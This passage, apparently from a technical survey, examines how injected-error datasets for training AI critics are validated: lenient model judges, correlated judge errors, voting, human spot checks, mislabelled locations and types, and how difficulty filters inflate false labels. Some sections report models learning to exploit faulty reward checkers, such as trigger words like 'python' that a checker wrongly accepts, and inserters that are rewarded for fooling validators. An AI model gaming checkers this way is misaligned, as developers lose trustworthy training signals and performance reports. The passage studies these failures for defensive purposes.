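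Judges also agree more when they have a record of the error. Zubeldia and colleagues gave models from three companies the record of an injected error and asked whether a review had found it. The correlation between any two models' verdicts was at least 0.90. A similar panel, with no record to consult, judged whether general complaints about the unaltered papers were justified. Those correlations were between 0.32 and 0.58.

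However, matching a review to a record assumes the record is true. A validator has to decide whether it is true, which is closer to the harder task. Model judges can make mistakes even when matching. In a pilot for *FLAWS*, a model judge compared critics' findings with the inserted errors and agreed with people in 84% of 190 cases, while a program that counted differing words agreed in 88%.

### How the explanation can mislead the judge

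The inserter's explanation saves the judge from working out what the edit does, but it also suggests the verdict. A judge may accept an explanation because it sounds plausible, without checking it.

In one example from *FLAWS*, the original paper studies reviewers who collude by bidding to review one another's work. It scores each match between a reviewer and a submission as *T*/2, where *T* measures how similar their texts are, from 0 to 1. A bid adds another *T*/2. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed the formula so that a bid adds 0.1 instead. Its explanation was that bids now matter far less, so the colluders could no longer get as many papers as reported.

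The edit misreports the formula behind the results, so it is an error. The reason on the label sounds right but is unproven. At *T* = 0.52, the average in one of the paper's datasets, a bid now adds 0.10 instead of 0.26, but when *T* is below 0.2, the edit makes a bid count for more. Whether the colluders would do worse overall depends on how the scores are spread, and someone would have to rerun the experiment to find out. The edit still passed every filter in the benchmark.

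A developer can reduce this influence by first asking the judge whether each version is correct, without revealing which is the original, and showing the explanation only afterwards. The order of the versions can also affect the verdict. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that one of the stronger judges it tested, MiniMax-M2.7, changed 14.7% of its verdicts when two answers swapped places. It is safer to ask in both orders and keep the edit only if the verdicts agree.

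### The filters in FLAWS

*FLAWS* starts with 623 papers from ICML 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 each listed the main claims of every paper, then wrote an error to undermine each claim and explained it. The errors then went through five filters, with each model judging its own errors in fresh sessions:

1. **Validity:** the model rejected edits that announced the error, only highlighted an existing weakness, or introduced no error.
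2. **Predicted difficulty:** the model rejected errors that it expected a model to find more than about 20% of the time.
3. **Matching:** a program rejected edits whose "original" passage did not closely match anything in the paper.
4. **Attempted detection:** the model searched the altered paper, knowing that it contained an error, and the researchers discarded any error it found.
5. **Compilation:** the researchers discarded altered papers that would not compile.

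Finally, they kept one error per paper for each inserting model, which left 713 errors.

| Errors remaining | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Written | 4,025 | 9,154 |
| After the validity filter | 4,008 | 9,105 |
| After predicted difficulty | 3,373 | 1,722 |
| After matching | 2,971 | 1,358 |
| After attempted detection | 1,560 | 632 |
| After compilation | 1,287 | 468 |
| One per paper | 448 | 265 |

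The validity filter removed less than 1% of each model's errors. GPT-5 rejected 81% of its remaining errors as too easy when given the same information, so the low rate does not reflect a general tendency to approve errors. The wording of the validity prompt may have made approval more likely, because it begins with the statement that the edit introduces a plausible oversight and describes the job as "very simple". When the researchers repeated the procedure on 100 computer science papers from outside machine learning, the filter rejected only 10 of 2,477 errors.

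The researchers checked 59 errors from each model by hand and judged 53 of Gemini's (90%) and 57 of GPT-5's (97%) to be genuine. With samples this small, the 95% confidence intervals are about 80–95% for Gemini and 88–99% for GPT-5, so the difference between the models could be due to chance.

The eight invalid edits restated an assumption, reframed a simplification or pointed out a limitation already implicit in the paper. The validity prompt instructed the judge to reject edits that only highlight an existing weakness. The sample probably came from the finished benchmark, in which case the judge had passed all eight. We can't tell from this what share of invalid edits the judge missed, because the later difficulty filters were more likely to keep invalid edits, which contain no real error for a model to find.

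The paper's limitations section gives a lower figure, 1 invalid error in 58. It comes from a random subset of 29 of the 59 papers, in which two annotators checked each error. All six of Gemini's invalid errors were in the other 30 papers. A random split would produce this about once in 76 times, so the annotators may have applied different standards to the two groups. Across all 118 errors, 7% were invalid, with an interval of about 3% to 13%.

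### Judges that rarely reject anything

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) measured how often judges miss invalid criticism. They had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by school students, then had each model judge all the feedback. People labelled the feedback from six of the models. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but rejected less than 25% of the invalid ones. Since only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid, a judge could miss most of them and still have high overall accuracy.

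A majority vote caught only 19.2% of the invalid comments. Rejecting a comment if any four of the 14 judges marked it invalid caught 30.9%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strictest single judge, caught 53.5% but also rejected about one in six valid comments.

To see what these rates would mean for a critic's training data, suppose a developer has 1,000 injected errors, of which 100 are false.

| Judge | Genuine errors kept | False errors kept | False share of those kept |
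|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts 96% of genuine, rejects 25% of false | 864 | 75 | 8.0% |
| Four objections out of 14 | 860 | 69 | 7.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro alone | 754 | 47 | 5.8% |

In this example, even the strictest judge leaves more than half of the original false share. These judges are old, and current models probably do better. Judging feedback on a program also differs from judging a known edit.

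Human labels can correct for this bias. If a share *g* of the errors is genuine, and a judge accepts a share *a* of the genuine errors and rejects a share *r* of the false ones, the share it accepts overall is

*P* = *ga* + (1 − *g*)(1 − *r*).

A developer who has measured *a* and *r* on a labelled sample can solve this for *g*:

*g* = (*P* − 1 + *r*) / (*a* + *r* − 1).

With *a* = 0.96 and *r* = 0.25, if a judge accepts 94% of the errors, the estimated share that are genuine is about 90%. If it accepts 93%, the estimate falls to 86%. A lenient judge's acceptance rate therefore gives an unreliable estimate of quality, because a change of one percentage point in the rate moves the estimate by almost five points.

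Jain and colleagues made the method more stable by fitting the rates of all 14 judges together. Using human labels for five of the models that wrote feedback, they estimated the valid share with a maximum error of 1.2 points, compared with 2.8 for the four-objection rule. A developer can use this method to estimate how many labels are false, but not to identify which ones.

### Testing a critique by its correction

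A judge can also assess whether a critique leads to a sound correction. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) use this idea in SCRIT, the training method described in *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models*. SCRIT mainly uses natural errors, from solutions that seven models wrote to maths problems. Given a correct reference solution, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct critiques each of these solutions and then writes a corrected version. The same model then judges the correction without the reference solution, and SCRIT keeps the critique only if the model finds no error in the correction.

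Without a reference, the model often approved wrong steps. When given one, it sometimes approved every step but the last, which it declared wrong because the answer didn't match the reference. A critique that hasn't located the error is unlikely to produce a sound correction, so the check can remove such critiques.

The check accepted 51.4% of 665,000 critiques. Acceptance was 91.8% for grade-school problems from GSM8K but 27.1% for olympiad problems. It also fell as the seven models' answers varied more, from 91.7% on problems with the fewest different answers to 15.5% on those with the most. Some of the rejected critiques were surely wrong, but the judge may also have rejected sound corrections that were too hard for it to assess.

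Tang and colleagues measured the check's effect by training on 10,000 examples with and without it. Removing it lowered accuracy at correcting solutions by 0.8 points, from 56.8% to 56.0%, and the F1 score for finding the first error by 3.0 points, from 40.2 to 37.2. Taking all the solutions from a single model changed accuracy by up to 0.9 points and the F1 score by up to 1.0, so the drop in accuracy may be noise, but the drop in F1 is more convincing.

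They also tried injected errors, having Qwen insert a bug into a correct solution and then criticise the result. With more training data, accuracy at correcting solutions fell to 49.0%, below the untrained model's 53.0%, while the main method reached 58.3%. The researchers blame simplistic and repetitive bugs, mostly basic arithmetic errors and confused variables. They don't report how many of the bugs were genuine, so false labels may have contributed too. Injection doesn't always fail, since the critic in *SPC* improved when it trained on injected errors, but that method also trained the generator and checked each error with rollouts.

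SCRIT's check would need to change before it could validate injected errors, because restoring the original always gives a sound correction, even if the edit was harmless. The judge would also have to find the edited version wrong when reading it alone.

### Voting and second looks

A judge that makes a random slip on one reading may not repeat it on the next. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) used this to label the steps of maths solutions without human labels or known answers. Like SCRIT, it used solutions that a model had written naturally. The judge, Qwen3-32B, checked each solution 16 times, and the paper compared two ways of counting the votes.

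Suppose 12 of the 16 checks mark a solution as wrong, nine because of step 2 alone and three because of step 4 alone. With voting on the whole solution, the verdict is "wrong", and the method picks one of those 12 checks at random as training data, with a one in four chance that it marks step 4. With voting on each step, only step 2 is judged wrong, by nine votes to seven, and the method picks a check that agrees with the majority on every step.

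In another method, meta-critique, a model checks the solution and then looks for mistakes in its own check, such as missed errors or false alarms. It merges these criticisms with the first check to produce a revised one.

Rahman and colleagues trained models on the labels from each method and tested them on ProcessBench. The table shows the F1 scores of models trained to give only verdicts and of models trained to also explain their verdicts.

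| Source of the labels | Verdicts only | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 63.9 | 59.8 |
| Meta-critique | 65.8 | 62.1 |
| Vote on the whole solution | 66.6 | 65.0 |
| Vote on the whole solution, then meta-critique | 66.9 | 63.7 |
| Vote on each step | 67.5 | 65.7 |
| Judge given the correct answer | 66.4 | 63.2 |

Voting on each step worked best. The researchers labelled 788 steps themselves without seeing the judge's labels, and agreed with the step votes 89% of the time, compared with 76% for a single check. Adding meta-critique to a vote on the whole solution improved results slightly in one column and worsened them in the other.

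The last row shows that giving a judge the answer has both a benefit and a drawback. Rahman and colleagues explain that a judge that knows the answer tends to approve flawed steps when the final answer is right and reject sound ones when it is wrong. Its labels were still better overall than those from a single check without the answer, but using 16 votes improved the labels more.

For injected errors, the judge could vote on each step of both versions.

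### Errors that the inserter and the judge share

Voting can't correct a mistake that a model makes almost every time. Suppose a model changes "independent" to "uncorrelated" in a paper that assumes joint normality, and wrongly labels the change as breaking the main theorem. A fresh session of the same model will probably confirm the false label. *FLAWS* is exposed to this problem because each model validated the errors it had inserted. The two models could have validated each other's errors with little extra work.

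This is different from a judge favouring its own company's models, which Zubeldia and colleagues tested for and did not find. Judges credited reviews by models from their own company slightly less often than the other judges did, by 1.4 points on astrophysics papers and 0.2 on machine-learning papers. But these judges had the record of each injection, so they had little need to rely on their own understanding of the science. The test therefore doesn't show that a model can spot its own misconceptions.

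The correlation between judges' errors gives a better idea of how much another judge adds. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always make the same ones. With *n* judges and an average correlation of *ρ*, the votes are worth about

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent votes. *SynthAVE* (2026), which labels e-commerce data, measured a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. At those rates, two judges from the same family are worth 1.3 independent votes and two from different families are worth 1.5.

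Repeated votes by one model can add little. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* found correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 within juries of a single Qwen3 model, which would make 16 votes worth barely more than one. Voting helped much more in ScalePRM, perhaps because checking a long solution gives a model more chances to make random slips, which voting can correct.

Large mixed panels are also less independent than they look. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that its nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected in the whole set if their errors were independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones, and changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors.

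A second judge from another model family is still worth adding. When *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) combined judges of sentiment and toxicity, adding the second judge reduced bias the most, and going beyond three helped little. A developer with more money would probably gain more from human checks than from a much larger panel of judges.

### What a human sample adds

People who understand the subject are less likely to share a model's misconceptions, and even a small sample of their judgements shows roughly how many false labels remain. If about 10% of the labels are false, estimating that share to within three percentage points takes a sample of nearly 400. The sample should include some errors that the judge rejected, so that the developer can estimate how many genuine errors are being discarded. If several models insert errors, each model's errors need a separate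 sample.

The result also depends on what people are asked to check. *FormalRx* reports an inspection in which 196 of 200 synthetic errors were in the correct category, with a 95% interval of about 95–99%. But in a separate evaluation in the same paper, the categories from the synthesis stage were 78.3% accurate, rising to 86.2% after a model had validated and corrected them. The judge seems to have improved the labels, but the two evaluations differ widely on how many were still wrong.

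People can be swayed by a plausible explanation too, so they should judge the edited passage before they read the label. This is practical for short pieces of work. Jain and colleagues took about 200 hours to label about 5,000 comments on student programs, or about 2.4 minutes each. At that rate, a sample of 400 would take about 16 hours, though errors in research papers would take much longer.

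## Wrong locations, wrong descriptions and extra errors

Even when an edit really has made the work wrong, its label can misstate where, how or why, or leave out another error. Suppose a problem asks how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 2 or 5, and a model solves it in five steps:

1. 50 of the numbers are divisible by 2.
2. 20 are divisible by 5.
3. That makes 70, but it counts the numbers divisible by both twice.
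4. A number divisible by both *a* and *b* is always divisible by *ab*, so these are the multiples of 10, and there are 10 of them.
5. The answer is 70 − 10 = 60.

The answer is right, so this solution would pass a final-answer check. But the general rule in step 4 is false, since 12 is divisible by both 4 and 6 but not by 24. The error is easy to miss because the rule works for 2 and 5.

An error generator now changes step 2 to "25 are divisible by 5" and updates the later steps, so step 3 gives 75 and step 5 gives 65. The label lists one error, in step 2.

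### Faults that spread or lie elsewhere

Steps 3 and 5 now give wrong numbers, although their arithmetic is sound. Researchers label such steps in different ways. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) labels nothing after the first error, because the correctness of later steps is hard to define. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) labels the whole solution up to each step, so every step from the first error onwards counts as wrong. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) labels a step wrong if it builds on an error, but right if it corrects the error or makes a sound fresh start. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), which covers reasoning about sound recordings, also labels a step wrong if it uses an earlier error to reach a new conclusion, but not if it merely restates the error.

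A critic that objects to the 75 in step 3 could therefore be right under one convention and wrong under another. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses categories that make the difference explicit. In this study, a larger "teacher" model lists the errors in a smaller "student" model's wrong solutions. A third model, which has the correct answer, then puts each listed error into one of four categories:

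| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New error | Wrong even if every earlier step were right | "25 are divisible by 5" |
| Propagated error | Sound reasoning from an earlier wrong result | 50 + 25 = 75 |
| Restatement | Repeats an earlier wrong result without new reasoning | A final line giving the answer as 65 |
| Not an error | The step is correct | Step 1 |

The researchers counted the first three categories as valid. Between 73% and 81% of the listed errors fell into them, depending on how well the teacher could continue from that point in the solution. The rest were not errors. This measure doesn't separate causes from consequences, so a critic could score well by objecting to the last line of every wrong solution.

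The study also shows that models readily carry errors forward. The researchers had the teacher continue 85 wrong student solutions from various points, using problems that the teacher usually solved. When the teacher started from scratch, it was right 82% of the time and reached the student's wrong answer 1% of the time. When it took over near the end, those figures were 29% and 35%. If a model finishes a solution after an injected error, many of the later steps are likely to inherit the error. A sensible rule would reward a critic for finding the injected error and neither reward nor punish it for reporting a later step that inherits it.

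The error can also appear to be somewhere other than the edit. Suppose a paper gives its sample size as 48 in two places and an edit changes the first to 58. A critic can see that the numbers conflict but may have no way to tell which is wrong. If it flags the second, it has found the conflict, but a scoring rule that compares locations would mark its answer wrong.

Checking locations and descriptions afterwards is difficult. For *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) collected 2,457 bugs that the maintainers of 20 software projects had fixed, and used models to describe and locate each one in an older version of the code. A model then reviewed all the entries and rejected 8.5%, for reasons that included a wrong location or a description that contradicted the code. The researchers checked 100 entries themselves and rejected 12. The model had rejected 17 of the same 100, but only six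 entries were rejected by both. Agreement was barely better than chance, so the researchers kept the whole set. These were natural bugs, and an injected error is easier to locate because the developer has the versions from before and after the injection.

### The wrong type

A developer who wants a balanced dataset may request a certain number of errors of each type and use the requested type as the label. This assumes that the model produces what it was asked for. Yang and Li (2026), in *Error as a Lens*, tested this on 20 university-level questions, mostly in mathematics, science and finance. They asked models for five kinds of student error:

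- a careless slip
- a gap in knowledge
- a misconception
- a wrong choice of method
- "structural blindness", a failure to see how the parts of a problem fit together.

Given only the question, definitions and examples, the models produced a usable error of the requested type 55% to 63% of the time. The best of the 27 combinations of model and procedure reached 71%. Yang and Li conclude that producing a specific kind of mistake is much harder than producing a wrong answer of any kind. This is plausible, since changing one number is enough to make an answer wrong, but a misconception has to shape the reasoning. However, their labels don't distinguish failed attempts that gave another type of wrong answer from those that gave a correct answer, so the experiment doesn't measure how much harder it is.

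The results also depend on which answers count as usable. Models asked for a gap in knowledge often wrote something like "I'm not fully sure", and Yang and Li excluded these answers because they don't contain a concrete mistake. Including them would raise GPT-5's average over seven procedures from 65% to 83%. In a pilot that gave GPT-5 the correct answers, 18% of its drafts did not show the requested type of error, including half of those meant to show structural blindness. In the main test, one researcher assigned the labels knowing which type the model had been asked for, which probably inflated the success rates.

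Filtering drafts with a model judge did little to raise the share that were usable. GPT-5 kept 92 of 100 of its own drafts, and the usable share rose from 62% to 65%. GPT-4o was stricter, keeping 38 of 100 drafts written by OpenAI's o3 model. The usable share rose from 62% to 66%, but most of the usable drafts were discarded.

Some errors don't have a single correct type. One of the study's examples gives the variance of a dataset with a standard deviation of 5 as √5. It is labelled a "misconception" because the student confused the two quantities, but a student who had never learned the definition could write the same thing. Similarly, the 25 in step 2 could come from a slip in dividing 100 by 5, or from misreading the problem and counting multiples of 4. A critic can't recover the intended type from the text, and penalising it for choosing another plausible type would teach it to guess.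 It would be better to use categories that depend only on the work, such as "wrong count", or to leave the type out of the score.

### Explanations that do not match the edit

Suppose the label's explanation for step 2 is that the count leaves out the number 100. The location is right, but the explanation is false, because leaving out a number would make the count too low, and 25 is too high.

A developer could test a label's explanation by checking whether it leads to a correct repair, as SCRIT does with critiques. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) used this test to choose training data in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*. A strong model answered a question, a weaker one criticised the answer, and the strong model revised it. They kept a critique only if the revised answer was correct and the critique was judged relevant and useful. They added the second condition because an answer can improve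 after a critique that is vague, irrelevant or not responsible for the improvement.

Their experiments show how much a model can improve even with a poor critique. They gave the strong model 16 attempts at each problem and counted the problems it solved at least once. In the "worst" condition, all 16 revisions used the same critique, where possible one that had turned a right answer into a wrong one.

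| Critique used for the revision | Science questions solved | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|
| No critique or revision | 83.8% | 77.8% |
| "Worst" critique | 83.3% | 88.0% |
| Random critique of one of the attempts | 87.4% | 88.5% |
| Each attempt's own critique | 90.4% | 90.8% |

On the instruction-following tasks, the worst critiques produced most of the improvement that proper critiques did. Much of this probably came from getting a second attempt, because the model in the first row never revised its answers. On the science questions, the worst critiques produced no improvement, so a repair test would be more informative there.

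The October distillation study has a more direct comparison. Its usual feedback describes each error and gives the correct answer. Replacing this with "Your solution contains errors. Check the previous reasoning and redo it" lowered the trained student's average score by only 1.46 points, from 54.57 to 53.11. With specific criticism but no answer, the average was 53.72, and the 0.61-point gap between this and the generic message is close to the variation between training runs. But the generic message came immediately after the last error the teacher had found, so its position gave the student a clue about where to look.

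A repair can succeed despite a false explanation because the model may be able to solve the problem without it. If told that step 2 leaves out the number 100, a competent model would recount the multiples of 5, get 20 and correct the answer to 60. To measure how much the explanation helps, a developer could run the repair once with the explanation and once with only the error's location. If both versions succeed equally often, the test gives no evidence that the explanation is true.

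The repair test can also reject good explanations. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) had six models review short programs, explain any fault and propose a fix. When the models correctly rejected a buggy program, 99.5% of their explanations identified the planted bug, but only 93.1% of their fixes passed the tests. So in at least 6% of these reviews, the model found the right bug but failed to repair it.

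Farrag assessed the explanations by comparing them with the edit. A judge saw the requirement, both versions of the program, the lines that differed, and the explanation without its proposed code. As a control, Farrag rewrote 30 explanations to blame an unchanged line, and the judges caught all 30. The same comparison could check a label's explanation before training, once a test has shown that the edited program is wrong.

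### Errors that the label leaves out

The middle column of this table shows how a critic would score on the altered solution if it earned a point for finding the labelled error and lost one for every other complaint. The last column shows its score under an "any real error" rule, where each confirmed error earns a point, each false complaint loses one and consequences score zero.

| Critique | Only step 2 counts | Any real error counts |
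|---|---|---|
| Step 2 should give 20 | +1 | +1 |
| The rule in step 4 is false | −1 | +1 |
| Both of these | 0 | +2 |
| Step 3 should give 70 | −1 | 0 |
| Step 1 should give 49 (false) | −1 | −1 |
| Step 2 should give 20, and step 1 should give 49 | 0 | 0 |

If only the error in step 2 counts, a critic that finds both errors scores the same as one that finds the error in step 2 and invents another. The first critic would score higher if it didn't mention step 4. If the training data also includes the original as an example of correct work, that critic would lose another point for reporting step 4 there.

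Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, used a rule like the one in the middle column. Thirty pieces of work each had five planted errors, and if a reviewer correctly found a defect that was there before the planting, it counted as a false positive. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the pieces, so some probably had such defects.

Farrag's results show that many of these apparent false alarms can be real. The study began with 424 programs labelled correct that had passed an audit using the strongest public tests available. Later counterexamples revealed defects in 79 of them (19%), many only at numerical limits such as integer overflow. When asked to explain and fix faults, the reviewers had appeared to reject 16.0% of correct programs. With corrected labels, this fell to 5.9%, or 8.7% if programs that fail only at a numerical limit still count as correct. The search for defects concentrated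 on programs that reviewers had rejected, so it would have missed faults that no reviewer noticed.

Counting only the labelled bugs as correct works very badly in large projects. Paina and colleagues had models search for bugs in the 20 projects, and in every run fewer than 9% of the findings matched a bug that the maintainers later fixed. But a panel of models tried to demonstrate a sample of the unmatched findings on real inputs and confirmed 84% of them. The researchers graded 180 findings from the sample by hand and agreed with the panel on 93% of those that both could decide.

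The "any real error" rule also has a drawback, because a critic can earn points for real errors that hardly matter. Paina and colleagues estimate that, at the current pace, more than two thirds of the valid bugs reported by models would remain unfixed for at least ten years. The models reported wrong arithmetic and comparisons about twice as often as maintainers fixed them, but found relatively few cases where the code failed to handle a supported kind of input. A developer could limit the reward for minor errors by giving more points for the planted error than for extra ones, or by weighting errors by severity.

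### When two errors interact

Extra errors can also interfere with the planted one. If an old bug makes a program crash on an empty list, no test with an empty list will reach a bug planted further down. A test that already fails because of the old bug can't confirm the new one, because it can't go from passing to failing.

In *Tricky²*, Granger, Khati and colleagues (2026) built a dataset for studying such combinations. They started with 3,043 programs containing human bugs and 1,361 corrected programs, all from programming contests. They then had GPT-5 and a smaller OpenAI model each add exactly one bug to every program, keeping any human bugs in place. In a trial on 135 difficult programs, a model repaired those with both kinds of bug less often than those with only one kind, and it repaired none of the C++ programs that had both.

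The result may simply reflect the need to fix both bugs, since a repair counted only if the program passed every test. A model that fixed each bug half the time, independently, would fix both only a quarter of the time. Granger and colleagues suggest that the bugs interact, but evidence of that would be a success rate below the product of the two separate rates. The sample was also small, with 15 C++ programs containing both kinds of bug. A model that could repair 10% of such programs would repair none of the 15 about one time in five.

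The dataset's own labels need checking too. The validation covered only syntax and compilation, so some of the added bugs may be harmless. The prompt specified exactly one new bug, but no check confirmed that the models added exactly one.

### Preventing and correcting these labels

The first precaution is to check the originals and confirm that the check itself works. Farrag found that one benchmark's tests defined their assertions but never ran them, so all 533 programs labelled correct had passed, as had 252 labelled buggy.

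Critics can help find faulty originals. In Farrag's study, the six reviewers were asked to explain and fix faults, and at least one of them rejected each of 135 supposedly correct programs. Counterexamples proved 77 of these defective, another 29 were ambiguous, and 23 had no defect that anyone could find. Running several critics over the originals and investigating their complaints would remove many bad originals, though not those whose errors every critic misses.

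Making only one edit per item keeps the label simple and makes a failure easier to attribute, although even a single edit can introduce two errors. If an edit has to touch several files, restoring the files one at a time shows which ones matter.

The developer can then compare the work before and after the change. In the five-step solution, steps 2, 3 and 5 differ. Redoing steps 3 and 5 from the altered number shows that they follow correctly, so they are consequences of the change in step 2. Step 4 is identical in both versions, so if a critic objects to it, the objection needs a separate check, because it is either false or about an error that was already there.

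For code, a good check is to run the critic's proposed fix and the supposedly correct program on the same new inputs. Farrag examined 82 cases in which the two gave different results. The input was valid under the requirement in 64 of these cases. Among those 64, the fix's output matched the requirement 57 times and the supposedly correct program's output matched it twice. The 82 cases came from just 28 programs, so these proportions are less certain than they look, but the method produces a specific input showing the difference, which a developer can add to the label.

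Checking every extra complaint would take a lot of work, and some will remain undecided. A developer can reward complaints that a witness or proof confirms, penalise those that a check refutes, and score the rest zero. A critic could then add vague complaints that nobody can settle without lowering its score, so the developer may also need to apply a small penalty for each undecided one.

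## How selecting for hard-to-find errors raises the share of false ones

A critic learns little from errors it already finds. In reinforcement learning, if every attempt at an example earns the same score, there is no better attempt to reinforce. Developers therefore often use a difficulty filter that keeps only errors some critic misses, as CriticGPT's contractors did with their one-in-three rule.

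Selecting for hard-to-find errors also selects for harmless edits. A good critic correctly reports nothing when an edit is harmless, but the filter counts this as a miss and keeps the edit.

### The arithmetic of selection

Suppose 5 of 100 edits are harmless, and a critic finds 80% of the 95 genuine errors. Keeping only the edits it misses leaves 19 genuine errors and all 5 harmless edits, which raises the share of false labels from 5% to 21%.

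In general, let *h* be the share of harmless edits before the filter, *d* the share of genuine errors that the critic finds, and *f* the share of harmless edits that it flags as errors anyway. The share of false labels afterwards is

*h*(1 − *f*) / [*h*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *h*)(1 − *d*)].

The filter multiplies the ratio of false to genuine labels by (1 − *f*)/(1 − *d*), where *f* is the share of harmless edits the critic flags and *d* is the share of genuine errors it finds. In this example, the multiplier is 5. If the critic flags 20% of harmless edits, the filter removes one of the five false labels, and false labels make up 17% of those that remain. The share stays at 5% only if the critic can't distinguish harmless edits from genuine errors and flags both at the same rate.

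| Genuine errors the critic finds | False share if it never flags harmless edits | False share if it flags 20% of them |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% |
| 80% | 21% | 17% |
| 95% | 51% | 46% |
| 99% | 84% | 81% |

So if a developer upgrades the critic but keeps the same source of errors, a larger share of the errors this filter selects will probably be false.

The false share also depends on the exact selection rule. Suppose the critic has an 80% chance of finding each genuine error on each try, independently. Keeping errors that it misses at least once in three tries gives a false share of 10%, while keeping only those it misses all three times gives 87%. Genuine errors vary in difficulty, which brings the two shares closer together. If the critic always found 80% of the genuine errors and never found the rest, both rules would give 21%.

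### A measurement on research proposals

Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) provide direct evidence of this effect in *Tampered ML*. They extracted experiment designs from published machine-learning papers and had a model introduce a methodological flaw into each with a small edit. Automatic checks had to confirm, among other things, that the edit changed the experiment and that a reader could detect the flaw without the paper. A difficulty filter then removed the pairs of original and edited designs that some models solved easily, leaving 1,858 pairs.

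Models saw each pair of designs in both orders and had to pick the sounder one. They succeeded only if they chose the original both times. People with graduate-level training in machine learning reviewed 210 pairs. They first compared the designs without knowing which was the original, then saw the intended flaw and judged whether it was real and consequential.

| How many of three strong models succeeded | Pairs in the benchmark | Pairs reviewed | Judged valid |
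|---|---|---|---|
| None | 290 | 79 | 66% |
| One | 229 | 43 | 74% |
| Two | 376 | 47 | 94% |
| All three | 963 | 41 | 93% |

After weighting the groups by size, the researchers estimate that 86% of the benchmark is valid. Keeping only the 290 pairs that all three models failed on would raise the share of invalid or ambiguous pairs from 14% to 34%.

By the same figures, all three models failed on about 12% of the valid pairs and 39% of the others, so selecting the pairs they all failed on multiplies the ratio of false to genuine labels by about 3.3. The multiplier would probably be higher for a critic that is allowed to report no error. These models had to choose one of the two designs, and a model that guesses will pick the original in both orders a quarter of the time, even if the edit is harmless.

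Reviewers may have marked some genuine flaws as ambiguous because the flaws were too subtle for them too, which could explain part of the pattern. Only one person reviewed each pair, and 82 of the 210 pairs came from outside the benchmark. But the gap between 66% and 93% is too large to be due to chance. In most of the rejected pairs, the reviewer agreed that the method had changed but not that it was clearly worse. Some changes were legitimate alternatives, and others mattered only under assumptions that the proposal didn't state.

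### Training the inserter to fool the critic

A filter can only choose among the edits it receives from the inserter, the model that writes the errors. If developers also train the inserter to fool the critic, they change which edits it writes.

Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, train an inserter against a model that classifies steps of maths solutions as correct or incorrect. The inserter rewrites a correct step and earns

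- 1 if the validator accepts the new step as wrong and the step checker passes it as correct
- 0 if the validator accepts it as wrong and the step checker catches it
- −1 if the validator decides that the step is still correct.

Suppose the validator recognises every genuine error and the step checker catches 80% of them. A genuine error then earns 0.2 on average. A harmless edit that always gets past the step checker earns 1 if the validator wrongly accepts it and −1 otherwise. If the validator accepts it with probability *a*, it earns 2*a* − 1 on average, which is more than 0.2 only when *a* is above 0.6.

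The penalty therefore discourages the inserter from relying on a validator's occasional mistakes, but it doesn't protect against consistent ones. If the validator always accepts a particular kind of harmless edit, that edit receives a reward of 1 every time, five times the reward for a genuine error.

Experiments with problem-solving models show how quickly models can find such blind spots during training. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes arithmetic tasks in which researchers deliberately made the answer checker faulty. When the checker wrongly accepted responses containing the word "python", the share of problems the model correctly solved on its first attempt fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. The share levelled off at 64.3% when the trigger was "Certainly" as the opening word. The model did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

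*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) points out that a model can learn to exploit a checker's faults through repeated feedback from the reward, without seeing how the checker works. Some faults are harder to exploit, though. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), a checker wrongly accepted answers whose length fell within a certain range. This only slowed learning in most settings, but it did more damage when the range was wide or close to the length the model would have used anyway.

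### When "different" counts as "wrong"

Juneja and colleagues' validator is a program that compares the new step with the original. The new step must be between half and twice as long as the original, moderately similar in meaning according to a standard text-similarity score, and changed in no more than 35% of its text. The program then looks for differences in algebra or numerical values, illegal operations such as division by zero, theorems used outside their conditions, and inconsistent units. It also compares the names, numbers and operators in the two steps and checks whether the variables keep their roles. The algebraic and numerical checks give no result when the program can't extract anything to evaluate.

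A step can differ from the original and still be true. Suppose the original step is "two of the six faces are odd, so the chance of an odd roll is 1/3", and the inserter writes "four of the six faces are even, so the chance of an even roll is 2/3". The numbers differ, but both statements are true. If the program treats the difference as an error, the inserter gets the full reward for a true statement, and training penalises the step checker for correctly passing it.

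Juneja and colleagues give no error rate for this validator. They write in their appendix that they set the thresholds "by validation" and that nearby values give similar results, but a stable result can still include many false labels. The formula for combining the checks appears to require all of them to detect a problem. The program can't work that way, because one of the paper's examples is a miscount of a die's odd faces, which involves no theorem or units.

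That example does show the inserter progressing to better errors. Late in training, it worked out the chance of rolling a 2 in each of two scenarios, then averaged them equally although one scenario was twice as likely. This gives 1/4 instead of 2/9, so the error is genuine. But the inserted step differs from the correct step printed with it by far more than the 35% limit, so either the example pairs it with the wrong step or the program didn't apply the limit as described.

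The trained step checker still agreed with human labels on part of PRM800K better than the alternatives did. It also guided four solver models on five maths benchmarks, where the individual scores imply an average gain of 2.3 percentage points over the strongest rival step checker, although the paper reports 3.4. False labels evidently didn't ruin the training, but we can't tell from these results how common they were.

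### Making difficulty a bonus

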